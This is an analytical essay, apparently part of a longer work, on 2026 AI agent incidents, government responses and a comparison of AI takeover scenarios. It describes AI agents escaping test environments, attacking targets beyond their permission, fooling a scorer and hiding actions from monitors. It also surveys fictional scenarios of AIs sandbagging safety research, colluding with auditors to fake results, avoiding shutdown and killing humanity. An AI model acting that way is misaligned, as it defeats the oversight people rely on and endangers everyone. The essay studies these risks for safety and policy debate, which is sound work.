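In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training for its next models, and it put off its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic, which had found its own agents escaping from test environments, announced that it had paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

OpenAI also turned the incident into a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it has permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model that September, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the new model never did. This is a good example of people turning a failure into a safety measure, though the figures come from OpenAI's test of its own product.

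The improvement doesn't seem to have carried over reliably. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. That same month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models.

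OpenAI used the second pause, which lasted 11 days, to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on October 1. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

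Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the repairs. By then the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity involving its agents.

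In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language article on the launch, reports that OpenAI rated the model "critical" for hacking risk. It was also the first model the company had released to the public with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had kept that model from the public, but a more capable successor was on sale within about two months.

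The companies noticed problems, paused some of their work, made fixes and shared what they had found, much as the gradualist argument predicts. They also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, and no pause lasted more than a few weeks.

### How governments responded

Some AI executives asked for help in slowing down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published earlier in the year, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommended limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. He warned that extreme demands would cause a backlash, and complained that enthusiasm for AI was driving many political decisions. By September he had gone further. His open letter to the industry, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.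 Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too.

American politicians were much less united. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Donald Trump still opposed regulation. A week later, two leading progressives proposed banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

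At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as audits, and leaves room for later regulation (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). In early December, it agreed the first deadlines with the companies. Each is to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

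Members of Congress wrote several bills that would do more. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

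The strongest proposal was the SAFE AI Act, which had sponsors from both parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast the companies' models improve. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of task that AIs can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time, or about sixfold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

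Laws that had already passed were also slow to take effect. New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until late 2027 and 2028.

Voters may have responded to AI faster than their governments. In the American midterm elections in November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Some of those voters were probably thinking of jobs or electricity bills, so the poll doesn't show how many feared a takeover. It does suggest that politicians could gain votes by restricting AI. But some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying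 against a special panel on AI, because it would take work away from their own committees.

Nearly five months after the attack, the United States had a voluntary agreement and several promising bills, but Congress had passed none of the main ones. That pace would be quick for ordinary legislation but much too slow if the next serious incident were a takeover attempt with a good chance of success.

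The response in 2026 is also weak evidence of how people would cope with an AI that was trying to take over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to fool a scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. As far as the investigators reported, they didn't fight to stay switched on, and nobody had to stop them by force. An AI seeking control could hide its actions, change its plans as people improved their defences, and try to influence the officials deciding how to respond. The pauses also did the companies little harm. OpenAI lost a few weeks of training and went on to release a better model, so nobody learned whether it would stop for a year if necessary.

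### Why people might waste the time

Competition makes long pauses much harder for a company than short ones. If abilities double every four months, a company that stops for 11 days falls about 6 percent behind where it would have been. If it stops for a year while its rivals carry on, their abilities grow eightfold. A company that leads by three months can pause for three months and still be level, but to pause for longer without falling behind, it has to trust its rivals to stop too.

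Countries face the same problem. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop human-level AI before anyone else. Rendall and colleagues think such a race would push both the United States and China to neglect safety. They also say China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States could start the race itself by acting on its fear of losing. Buterin adds that a clear winner wouldn't make people safe, because nobody would be strong enough to resist the winner's AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

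Profit can also lead a company to take risks that are bad for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn $10 billion but carries a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that costs $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times what the company would earn. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, far less than the $10 billion it would earn. The SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for unintended harm that their models do to others. This would help with ordinary accidents, but no court could collect $100 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion, and nobody could be compensated if the disaster killed everyone.

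People also become more dependent on AI as time passes. OpenAI's September pause stopped training and the company's own use of its most advanced models. Withdrawing AI from hospitals, banks and power grids that rely on it would be far harder. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a widely used AI is planning a takeover. Switching it off would be an easy decision if that only disrupted programmers' work for a week, but a terrible one if it stopped food deliveries. So warnings may have to become more alarming each year to get the same response.

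This dependence weakens the case for a gradual transition, because people would come to rely on AI during the same years in which they could learn to control it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control over the future just by depending on AI, even if no AI attempts a takeover. In their account, people hand one job after another to AI, usually for good reasons, until the institutions that run society no longer need people.

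The argument is that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they need people. Governments have needed them to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies have needed employees and customers. A ruler who made everyone miserable could expect strikes, lost tax revenue and soldiers who refused to fire on their neighbours. If AIs can do the work and the fighting, people lose this leverage over their rulers even if every law stays the same.

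For example, suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work. If a quarter of the workers strike over its policies, it loses 20 percent of its revenue and has to listen. Once AIs do most of the work, taxes on people might bring in only 4 percent of revenue. The same strike would then cost the government 1 percent, and it could keep its policies. Some countries with large oil revenues are already in a similar position. They can pay for an army and a bureaucracy without taxing their citizens much, and many of them are not very democratic.

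Companies and governments would have strong reasons to keep automating. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to one with faster and cheaper AIs, and a country that insisted on human generals might fear losing a war. Each change would make the next one easier. The owners of AI companies could use their wealth to influence politicians, who could pass laws that favour more automation. AIs would produce more and more of the news and entertainment, which could make people comfortable with the changes or leave them unable to agree on what was wrong.

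In this account, people as a whole could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. No single event would need to alarm anyone. Replacing a factory's last human manager isn't a warning sign in the way an attack on another company is, so people might wait for a clear danger signal that never came.

People might still live well for a long time, supported like pensioners by a rich economy, but they would depend on institutions that gained nothing by keeping them alive.

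### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection is that people rarely give up power so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He thinks both treat the public as onlookers, describing feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, strikes and new laws.

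Jedlička's first examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines two decades later. He sees early signs of the same resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies and in the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which was partly about AI. He adds that many of the workers threatened this time are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. People may also resist a machine simply because they feel it is taking away their freedom to choose.

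Jedlička expects society to split over AI. People whose jobs and income depend on it might defend it, as might some who have grown up with AI companions, while those who have lost work or status might form a movement against it. The outcome would differ between countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and might absorb the shock better, and China's government can control the technology and what people say about it. He therefore thinks a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

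His most original suggestion is that the upheaval could come before the technology. If enough people believe that superintelligence is near, they may act on that belief and change what happens, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity". Predicting an AI takeover could therefore help prevent one. The response to the Hugging Face attack offers modest support for this idea, since many of the politicians and voters who wanted limits on AI were reacting to what it might do next.

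Jedlička's critique is right that the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe is far from automatic. It shows that people would probably resist, but not that they would win, which is harder to show. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the mills kept their machines. He also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the system it opposed. He offers his ideas to help people imagine more possible futures and doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

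He notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI-run security forces to contain it. Whether they are right depends mostly on when people revolt. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios couldn't make their programmes without writers, and losing five months of work was expensive. The same strike would achieve very little if the studios' AIs could already write the scripts.

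## How takeover scenarios combine killing, speed and human response

Whether people resist in time depends on the order of events. A general argument can leave that order vague, but a takeover scenario, which is a story about how AIs might gain control, has to specify it. Its writer must decide how fast the AIs improve, what people notice and what happens to people afterwards.

In the classic takeover scenario, familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Christiano (2019) thought failure would probably look different, and described two slower scenarios in *What failure looks like*. In his later third scenario, people keep fixing problems until the fixes stop working. The AI researcher Andrew Critch added two scenarios, Production Web and Flash Economy. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic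 Processes (RAAPs)* is about ways humanity could die out without any single person or AI being the cause.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "soft takeoff" in which one AI gradually pulls ahead of many others. He later wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the leading company races on and one in which it slows down. Yudkowsky and Soares devote a third of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about an AI named Sable.

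| Scenario | Speed | Number of AIs | Do people die? | By-product or obstacle? | Why nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rapid superintelligence | Sudden | One | Usually everyone | Either | No time after release |
| Flash Economy | Months | Several | Everyone | By-product | People get rich, then dependent |
| Production Web | Years | Many | Everyone | By-product | Profit and lobbying |
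| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Years | Many | Perhaps not | Neither | Life looks good on paper |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Years, then a sudden breakdown | Many | Not specified | Obstacle, if at all | AIs obey until a crisis |
| Christiano's later story | Years | Many | Everyone dies or loses all power | Obstacle | Repairs work for a while |
| Soft takeoff | Years, then one AI pulls ahead | One winner among many | Not specified | Not specified | The leader outgrows its rivals |
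| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence in 2027, killing in 2030 | Two, which merge | Everyone | Obstacle | Rivalry with China, trust in the AI |
| Sable | One night to become dangerous, then a slower expansion | One, in many copies | Everyone | Either | People need its help against a disease |

A slow scenario can be as deadly as a fast one. Production Web and the first part of *What failure looks like* both take years, but Production Web ends in extinction, while the other may leave people alive. The death toll depends more on what the AIs want than on how quickly they take over.

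People could also die as casualties of a war between AIs, even if they own nothing the AIs want and don't stand in their way. In one variation, countries hand their armies to AIs that faithfully serve their commanders but are bad at predicting one another. The AIs misjudge their chances of winning, start arms races and fight wars they committed to in advance.

Researchers don't agree on which kind of scenario is most likely. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed people working on AI safety and governance, asking them to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, which could mean extinction or a permanent loss of control. On average, respondents gave a 16 percent chance that the cause was a superintelligence of the classic kind, 18 percent that it was the first part of *What failure looks like*, and 16 percent that it was the second. They gave 26 percent to war and misuse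 of AI combined, and the remaining quarter to everything else.

### Production Web

In the Production Web scenario, companies build AIs to maximize output. One might run steel mills, another might design machines and a third might handle shipping. They trade with each other and gradually form a network that keeps growing by itself. None of them is told to hurt anyone. But the AIs preserve drinking water and breathable air only as far as their machines need them, so as industry grows, it uses up what people need to live.

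This happens over several years, and people can see that they are losing control, but many of them benefit from what is happening. Shareholders earn enormous profits, which they can spend on lobbying against new rules. By the time the damage is undeniable, the AIs are strong enough to protect their factories.

Flash Economy reaches the same end much faster. Several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting. The first year is wonderful for people, many of whom get free housing and food, while the AIs influence the news to keep everyone cheerful. By the second year, people depend completely on the machines. A country that tries to slow down soon falls behind, and the factories are too well defended to attack.

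Critch expects organizations that want only more resources to outcompete those with other aims, such as helping people have good relationships with their children. One critic replied that efficient investment doesn't determine what a society does with the profits. The critic also thought the AIs in Critch's story must each be misaligned, since their decisions end up killing the people they are supposed to work for.

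Competition alone would take a long time to eliminate kinder firms. Suppose two groups of firms start out the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 30 percent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its growth on people and grows by 27 percent. The first group has about 61 percent of the total after 20 years and about 91 percent after a century.

But people could die even if the kinder firms survived. If half of all industry used no harmful energy, the other half would do the same damage one doubling later, which takes less than three years at 30 percent annual growth. People would therefore need a way to restrain the worst firms, however many good ones there were. This is the most convincing part of Production Web, because people already find it hard to stop pollution when the polluters are rich and live in several countries.

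### The first *What failure looks like* story

Christiano's first story starts from the fact that machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure. People use AIs to run police forces, companies and factories, and train them to reduce reported crime, raise reported life satisfaction and increase wealth on paper. Those figures are useful as long as they reflect what people want. But a police AI can reduce reported crime either by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report. As AIs become more capable, they get better at both, and the second may be easier.

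In this scenario, the AIs' goals slowly gain influence over the future and human goals lose it, without an uprising or a particular day on which people lose control. Some people notice that things are going wrong, but few disasters are bad enough to unite everyone else with them. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that here the AIs pursue goals that differ slightly from what people meant.

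If the AIs have to keep reported life satisfaction high, they may let people survive because killing them would lower the figures. Mass death is hard to hide if people have designed the surveys, cameras and records well. One comparison of the scenarios includes a guess that there is about an even chance the AIs would leave at least some people alone, though mostly without power.

In Christiano's later story, the measures are easier to fool. A factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report excellent results that don't reflect any actual revenue. People discover the fraud and add better checks, which work for a while. Eventually the AIs find it easier to control what the sensors show than to improve the world. Since people could still switch the sensors back or correct the records, the AIs kill them or take away all their power.

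These endings differ less than they seem to, because even in the first story the AIs care about the figures rather than the people they describe. An AI that learned to fake every survey and camera feed would no longer need anyone to be alive.

The second part of *What failure looks like* is more violent. Its AIs have picked up a drive for influence during training, and they behave well at first because people shut down the ones that don't. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack strains some automated systems. As these start to fail, they strain others, which fail too. Afterwards, people are left with powerful AIs they can't remove.

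### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs do more and more of its research. By September 2027, the company's latest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects.

An older AI finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been devoting some of their ability to sabotaging that research. Tools for examining the model's internal activity show that it often thinks about deception and takeover. OpenBrain's safety team writes a memo, somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the public is furious. But the evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of OpenBrain and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep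 using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 doesn't seize power straight away, because people could still shut it down. Instead, it gives politicians excellent advice, trades favours and makes itself indispensable. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the company's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. December 2027 is probably the last month when people have a plausible chance of keeping control.

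The killing comes two and a half years later. In the meantime, American and Chinese AIs each convince their own side that the other country is building terrible weapons. By the end of 2028, factories in special economic zones are producing a million robots a month. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with a single new AI, which is supposedly designed to help everyone flourish but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. People are rich and well entertained, and they trust the new AI more with each peaceful week.

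In one scenario, the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. It expands around people for about three months. In mid-2030, the AI finds people too much of an obstacle, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. It keeps scans of some human brains.

By the time the AI kills people, they are no longer a serious threat, so it kills them mainly because they occupy land it wants. A small change in the AI's goals could change this ending, since even slight concern for people might be enough to save them. An AI with that concern could still take over in exactly the same way and leave people alive but powerless.

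The other ending begins with the same warning. OpenBrain stops using Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds AIs whose reasoning people can read. These AIs help solve alignment, and people survive. A small committee of company and government leaders ends up controlling the superintelligence, and happens to use its power fairly well. The writers prefer the choice to slow down but don't recommend either ending as a plan.

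### What slow scenarios have to explain

Two researchers who compared these scenarios in 2021 noticed that the fast and slow ones rest on different assumptions. A fast scenario may require people to make only one or two bad decisions, such as building the AI and releasing it, because they have no time to respond afterward. A slow scenario gives people years of warnings and chances to respond, so its writer has to explain why they keep using dangerous AIs anyway.

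The slow scenarios therefore assume stronger competitive pressure. Companies want profits, and armies fear falling behind. Investors may make AI developers rich long before the technology has proved its worth, giving them money for lobbying. The evidence can also be confusing, because an AI might hide its aims, or its mistakes might take years to show up, while medicine improves and incomes rise.

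The slow scenarios can work with less capable AIs. A single AI that starts with nothing has to hack systems or persuade people to gain control of everything it needs. The AIs in Production Web already run factories when their interests clash with people's, and those in the first part of *What failure looks like* never have to fight. In the second part, they can strike during a crisis, when people are weaker than usual.

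A long series of human mistakes can be fairly likely if the mistakes share a cause. If people have to make five bad decisions, each with an 80 percent chance, the whole series has a 33 percent chance when the decisions are independent. But if the same commercial pressure caused all of them, people who gave in once would probably give in every time, and the chance could be close to 80 percent.

People have acted with restraint in the face of some dangers but not others. Nuclear powers have not used their nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even when they might have gained an advantage, partly because the danger was obvious and immediate. With climate change, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus was forming by the 1980s, but emissions kept growing. If a rogue AI quickly harmed the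 company that built it, that company would have good reason to stop, as nuclear powers did. If the harm came slowly and fell mostly on other people, climate change would be the better comparison.

It is also unclear how far ahead one AI must be to defeat everyone else. It could start with little power and gain more by winning people over, which is largely how Hitler went from controlling almost nothing in 1920 to controlling much of Europe twenty years later. Another view is that an AI would need a large share of the world's wealth, weapons or computers, since everyone would unite against it.

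Kokotajlo's soft takeoff depends on the same question. If AI made technology advance a hundred times as fast, a one-year lead might be worth as much as a century's lead today. But if the rest of society sped up equally, including how fast rivals copy and steal ideas, a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a century's lead is now. The truth is probably in between, because AIs may speed up research more than they speed up the spread of its results.

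### When repairs make things worse

These scenarios are most dangerous when people can correct AIs' misbehaviour only until the AIs become too capable for the fixes to work. If fixes always work, people can keep improving their AIs until even the most powerful are safe. If fixes never work, people will see repeated failures while the AIs are still fairly weak, and may refuse to build stronger ones.

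In that case, people fix the visible problems and, because the fixes seem to work, don't look for the underlying cause. Each repair makes the AIs look more trustworthy, so people give them more responsibility. Christiano's later story follows this pattern, and so does the race ending of *AI 2027*, where some quick retraining makes the warning signs go away.

According to the 2021 comparison, AI was probably heading for this middle case. Developers train AIs largely by rewarding results that look good to people, which works until an AI can make bad results look good. OpenAI's trouble keeping successive models within their limits in 2026 gives this view some support, though the company did catch the problem when it recurred.

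It would be a mistake to hope for AIs that nobody can repair. Early disasters might persuade people to stop, but they could also wreck the institutions people need for stopping. For instance, an AI adviser might mislead a government into terrible policies, and autonomous weapons might attack a city before anyone could disable them. After several such disasters, even a fairly weak AI could take over. Early failures might also be rare if AIs learned to plan far ahead before they learned to share human goals. The factory's AI and its auditor would each predict that people would eventually uncover their fraud, so they would behave honestly until they were much stronger.

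### A gradual rise lasting a few years

In some scenarios between the extremes, AI improves continuously but the whole transition takes only three or four years. These scenarios build on a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AIs with nearly human ability. No single AI can seize power at the start, and people have time to recover from their first mistakes.

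In the most optimistic version, the AIs mostly do what people ask. Before AIs become able to design weapons that could destroy the world, people ask the ones they still control to find a defence. The defence works, although people don't fully understand it.

In another version, the AIs are somewhat misaligned but want many different things. They keep markets, property and courts because they find them useful, and people live under the same laws as the AIs. People's position is like that of Native Americans in the United States today, who lost most of their land and power but still have legal rights. Kokotajlo thinks something like this has only about a 5 percent chance of working.

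The comparison also suggests why it might fail. Native tribes still have some land partly because many Americans came to think that taking it was wrong. It also helps that the tribes could inflict heavy losses in a final conflict, and that other groups would fear being next. Misaligned AIs might not care whether taking from people is wrong, and each year people would be less able to hurt them. The AIs might also leave people out of their alliances, as Europeans at times left out native people.

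The outcome could depend heavily on how the AIs divided into factions. If every copy of a company's model has the same values, there might be only three to ten factions, one for each leading company. Each faction would act almost like a single agent and would have little need for the laws that protect individuals. The factions could make treaties with one another, but humanity would be a weak negotiator because its billions of people have competing aims.

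A gradual rise allows some responses that would be useless against a sudden superintelligence. A government could offer an amnesty to any misaligned AI that admits what it wants, and give it some of that, such as a million paperclips or its own data centre where it would be left alone. An AI that could take over the world would turn this down, but a weaker one that expected its developers to replace it might accept. Researchers could then work out where its training went wrong and recall other copies of the same model. Kokotajlo mainly worries that people would break the promise, since a frightened public might not want a confessed enemy running in a data centre. He would like someone important to set up a way to guarantee such deals in advance.

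People could also refuse to build more AIs once they saw the danger, but the history of the Americas suggests they might not. Native leaders often understood the danger from Europeans but still asked them for help in local wars. If one side had British support, the other needed French support. For the same reason, the United States and China might each bring in AIs they didn't quite trust.

In these scenarios, people have several chances to change course, but only three or four years to do so, about one presidential term.

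### What a story can prove

Every detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as told. A story with six independent details, each with a 50 percent chance, has a less than 2 percent chance of happening in full. Its ending can be much more likely, because many different stories can lead to it. Thirty such stories, no two of which could happen together, would have a combined chance of 47 percent.

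But the stories may all depend on the same assumption. If each also requires developers to build a misaligned AI without realizing it, and the chance of that is 20 percent, the combined chance falls to about 9 percent. Writing thirty more stories that depend on this assumption would not be evidence that it is true.

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's story follows from one detail, a new technique that makes an AI called Sable smarter the more chips it runs on. Galvanic, the company developing Sable, gives it some hard mathematics problems and runs it on all the company's chips at once. Sable works out how to escape and plants its aims in the version that Galvanic releases to the public. Copies of Sable then steal cryptocurrency and rent computers.

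Sable can't yet kill everyone, because nobody would be left to keep its computers running. Instead it releases a disease that seems like a mild cold but causes a dozen cancers, on average, a month later. People give Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures and let AIs take over the work of the sick. Once Sable no longer needs people, it either kills them directly or expands its industry until the heat kills them.

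One reviewer objects that the new technique looks like a plot device. It turns a world of competing, slowly improving AIs into one where a single AI becomes dangerous overnight, which many critics of the book doubt would happen. The book's online companion defends the choice in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* It points out that ChatGPT had no real equal when it came out, and that small differences can matter enormously. If each neutron in a nuclear reaction produces 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about an eighth of its starting size after a hundred rounds and eventually dies out. At 1.02, it grows sevenfold in the same number of rounds and goes on to explode. The example illustrates a threshold well, but it doesn't show that AI has one.

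Another page of the companion, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, describes the scenario as especially slow and comprehensible, because Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent at once. Yudkowsky and Soares regard what seems contrived to the reviewer as a concession to the reader. The reviewer already disagreed with them about how suddenly AI might become dangerous, and the story gives neither side much reason to change its mind.

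Some parts of the story have counterparts in real life. The source list for a video version by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, includes experiments in which AIs resisted being shut down and a case in which one seemed to notice that it was being tested. These examples make those parts of the story more believable, but they are much weaker evidence that all of them would occur in one AI at a time when people couldn't stop it.

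In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is on the same list, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu sharply criticize the book. They write that a book with such a confident title should be full of evidence, but that this one relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables, and that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the companion, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book rather than on the Sable story, any detail of which could be wrong. They think the story's ending is predictable because nearly all routes lead to it, much as a chess beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories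 make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

This is a reasonable defence of telling the story, but it only partly answers the complaint about evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same ending whether AI makes a sudden breakthrough, stalls for a decade or improves gradually without a breakthrough, so observations about the speed of progress could not count much against their conclusion. A better test would be evidence about whether training gives AIs the goals their developers intend. The challenge to write a happy story is also weaker than it sounds, because *AI 2027* includes one. It begins from the same starting point as the disaster, and its AI companies still have a dangerous AI and struggle to align its successor.

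*AI 2027* is easier to test because it gives dates and numbers, which were meant to let people check later who was right. It cites a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, which it describes as wrong about many things but surprisingly successful overall. That scenario predicted AIs that reason step by step, broad limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. This is a good record, but *AI 2027* lists the successes in more detail than the failures, and one successful forecaster may have been partly lucky.

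In November 2025 they added a note to the newer forecast saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They are much less certain about everything after 2026, because by then AIs would be speeding up their own development. In the scenario, AIs take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The writers think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

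The scenario's account of human behaviour is harder to assess. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain's committee votes to carry on. OpenAI's response is mildly encouraging, but OpenBrain faces a harder choice because it would have to give up its best researcher with a rival two months behind. OpenAI's pauses lasted less than two months.

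The scenario's prediction that people die in 2030 depends on the AIs' goals, which the writers admit they are very unsure about. Even if every prediction about AI's abilities came true on time, that would not confirm the deaths.
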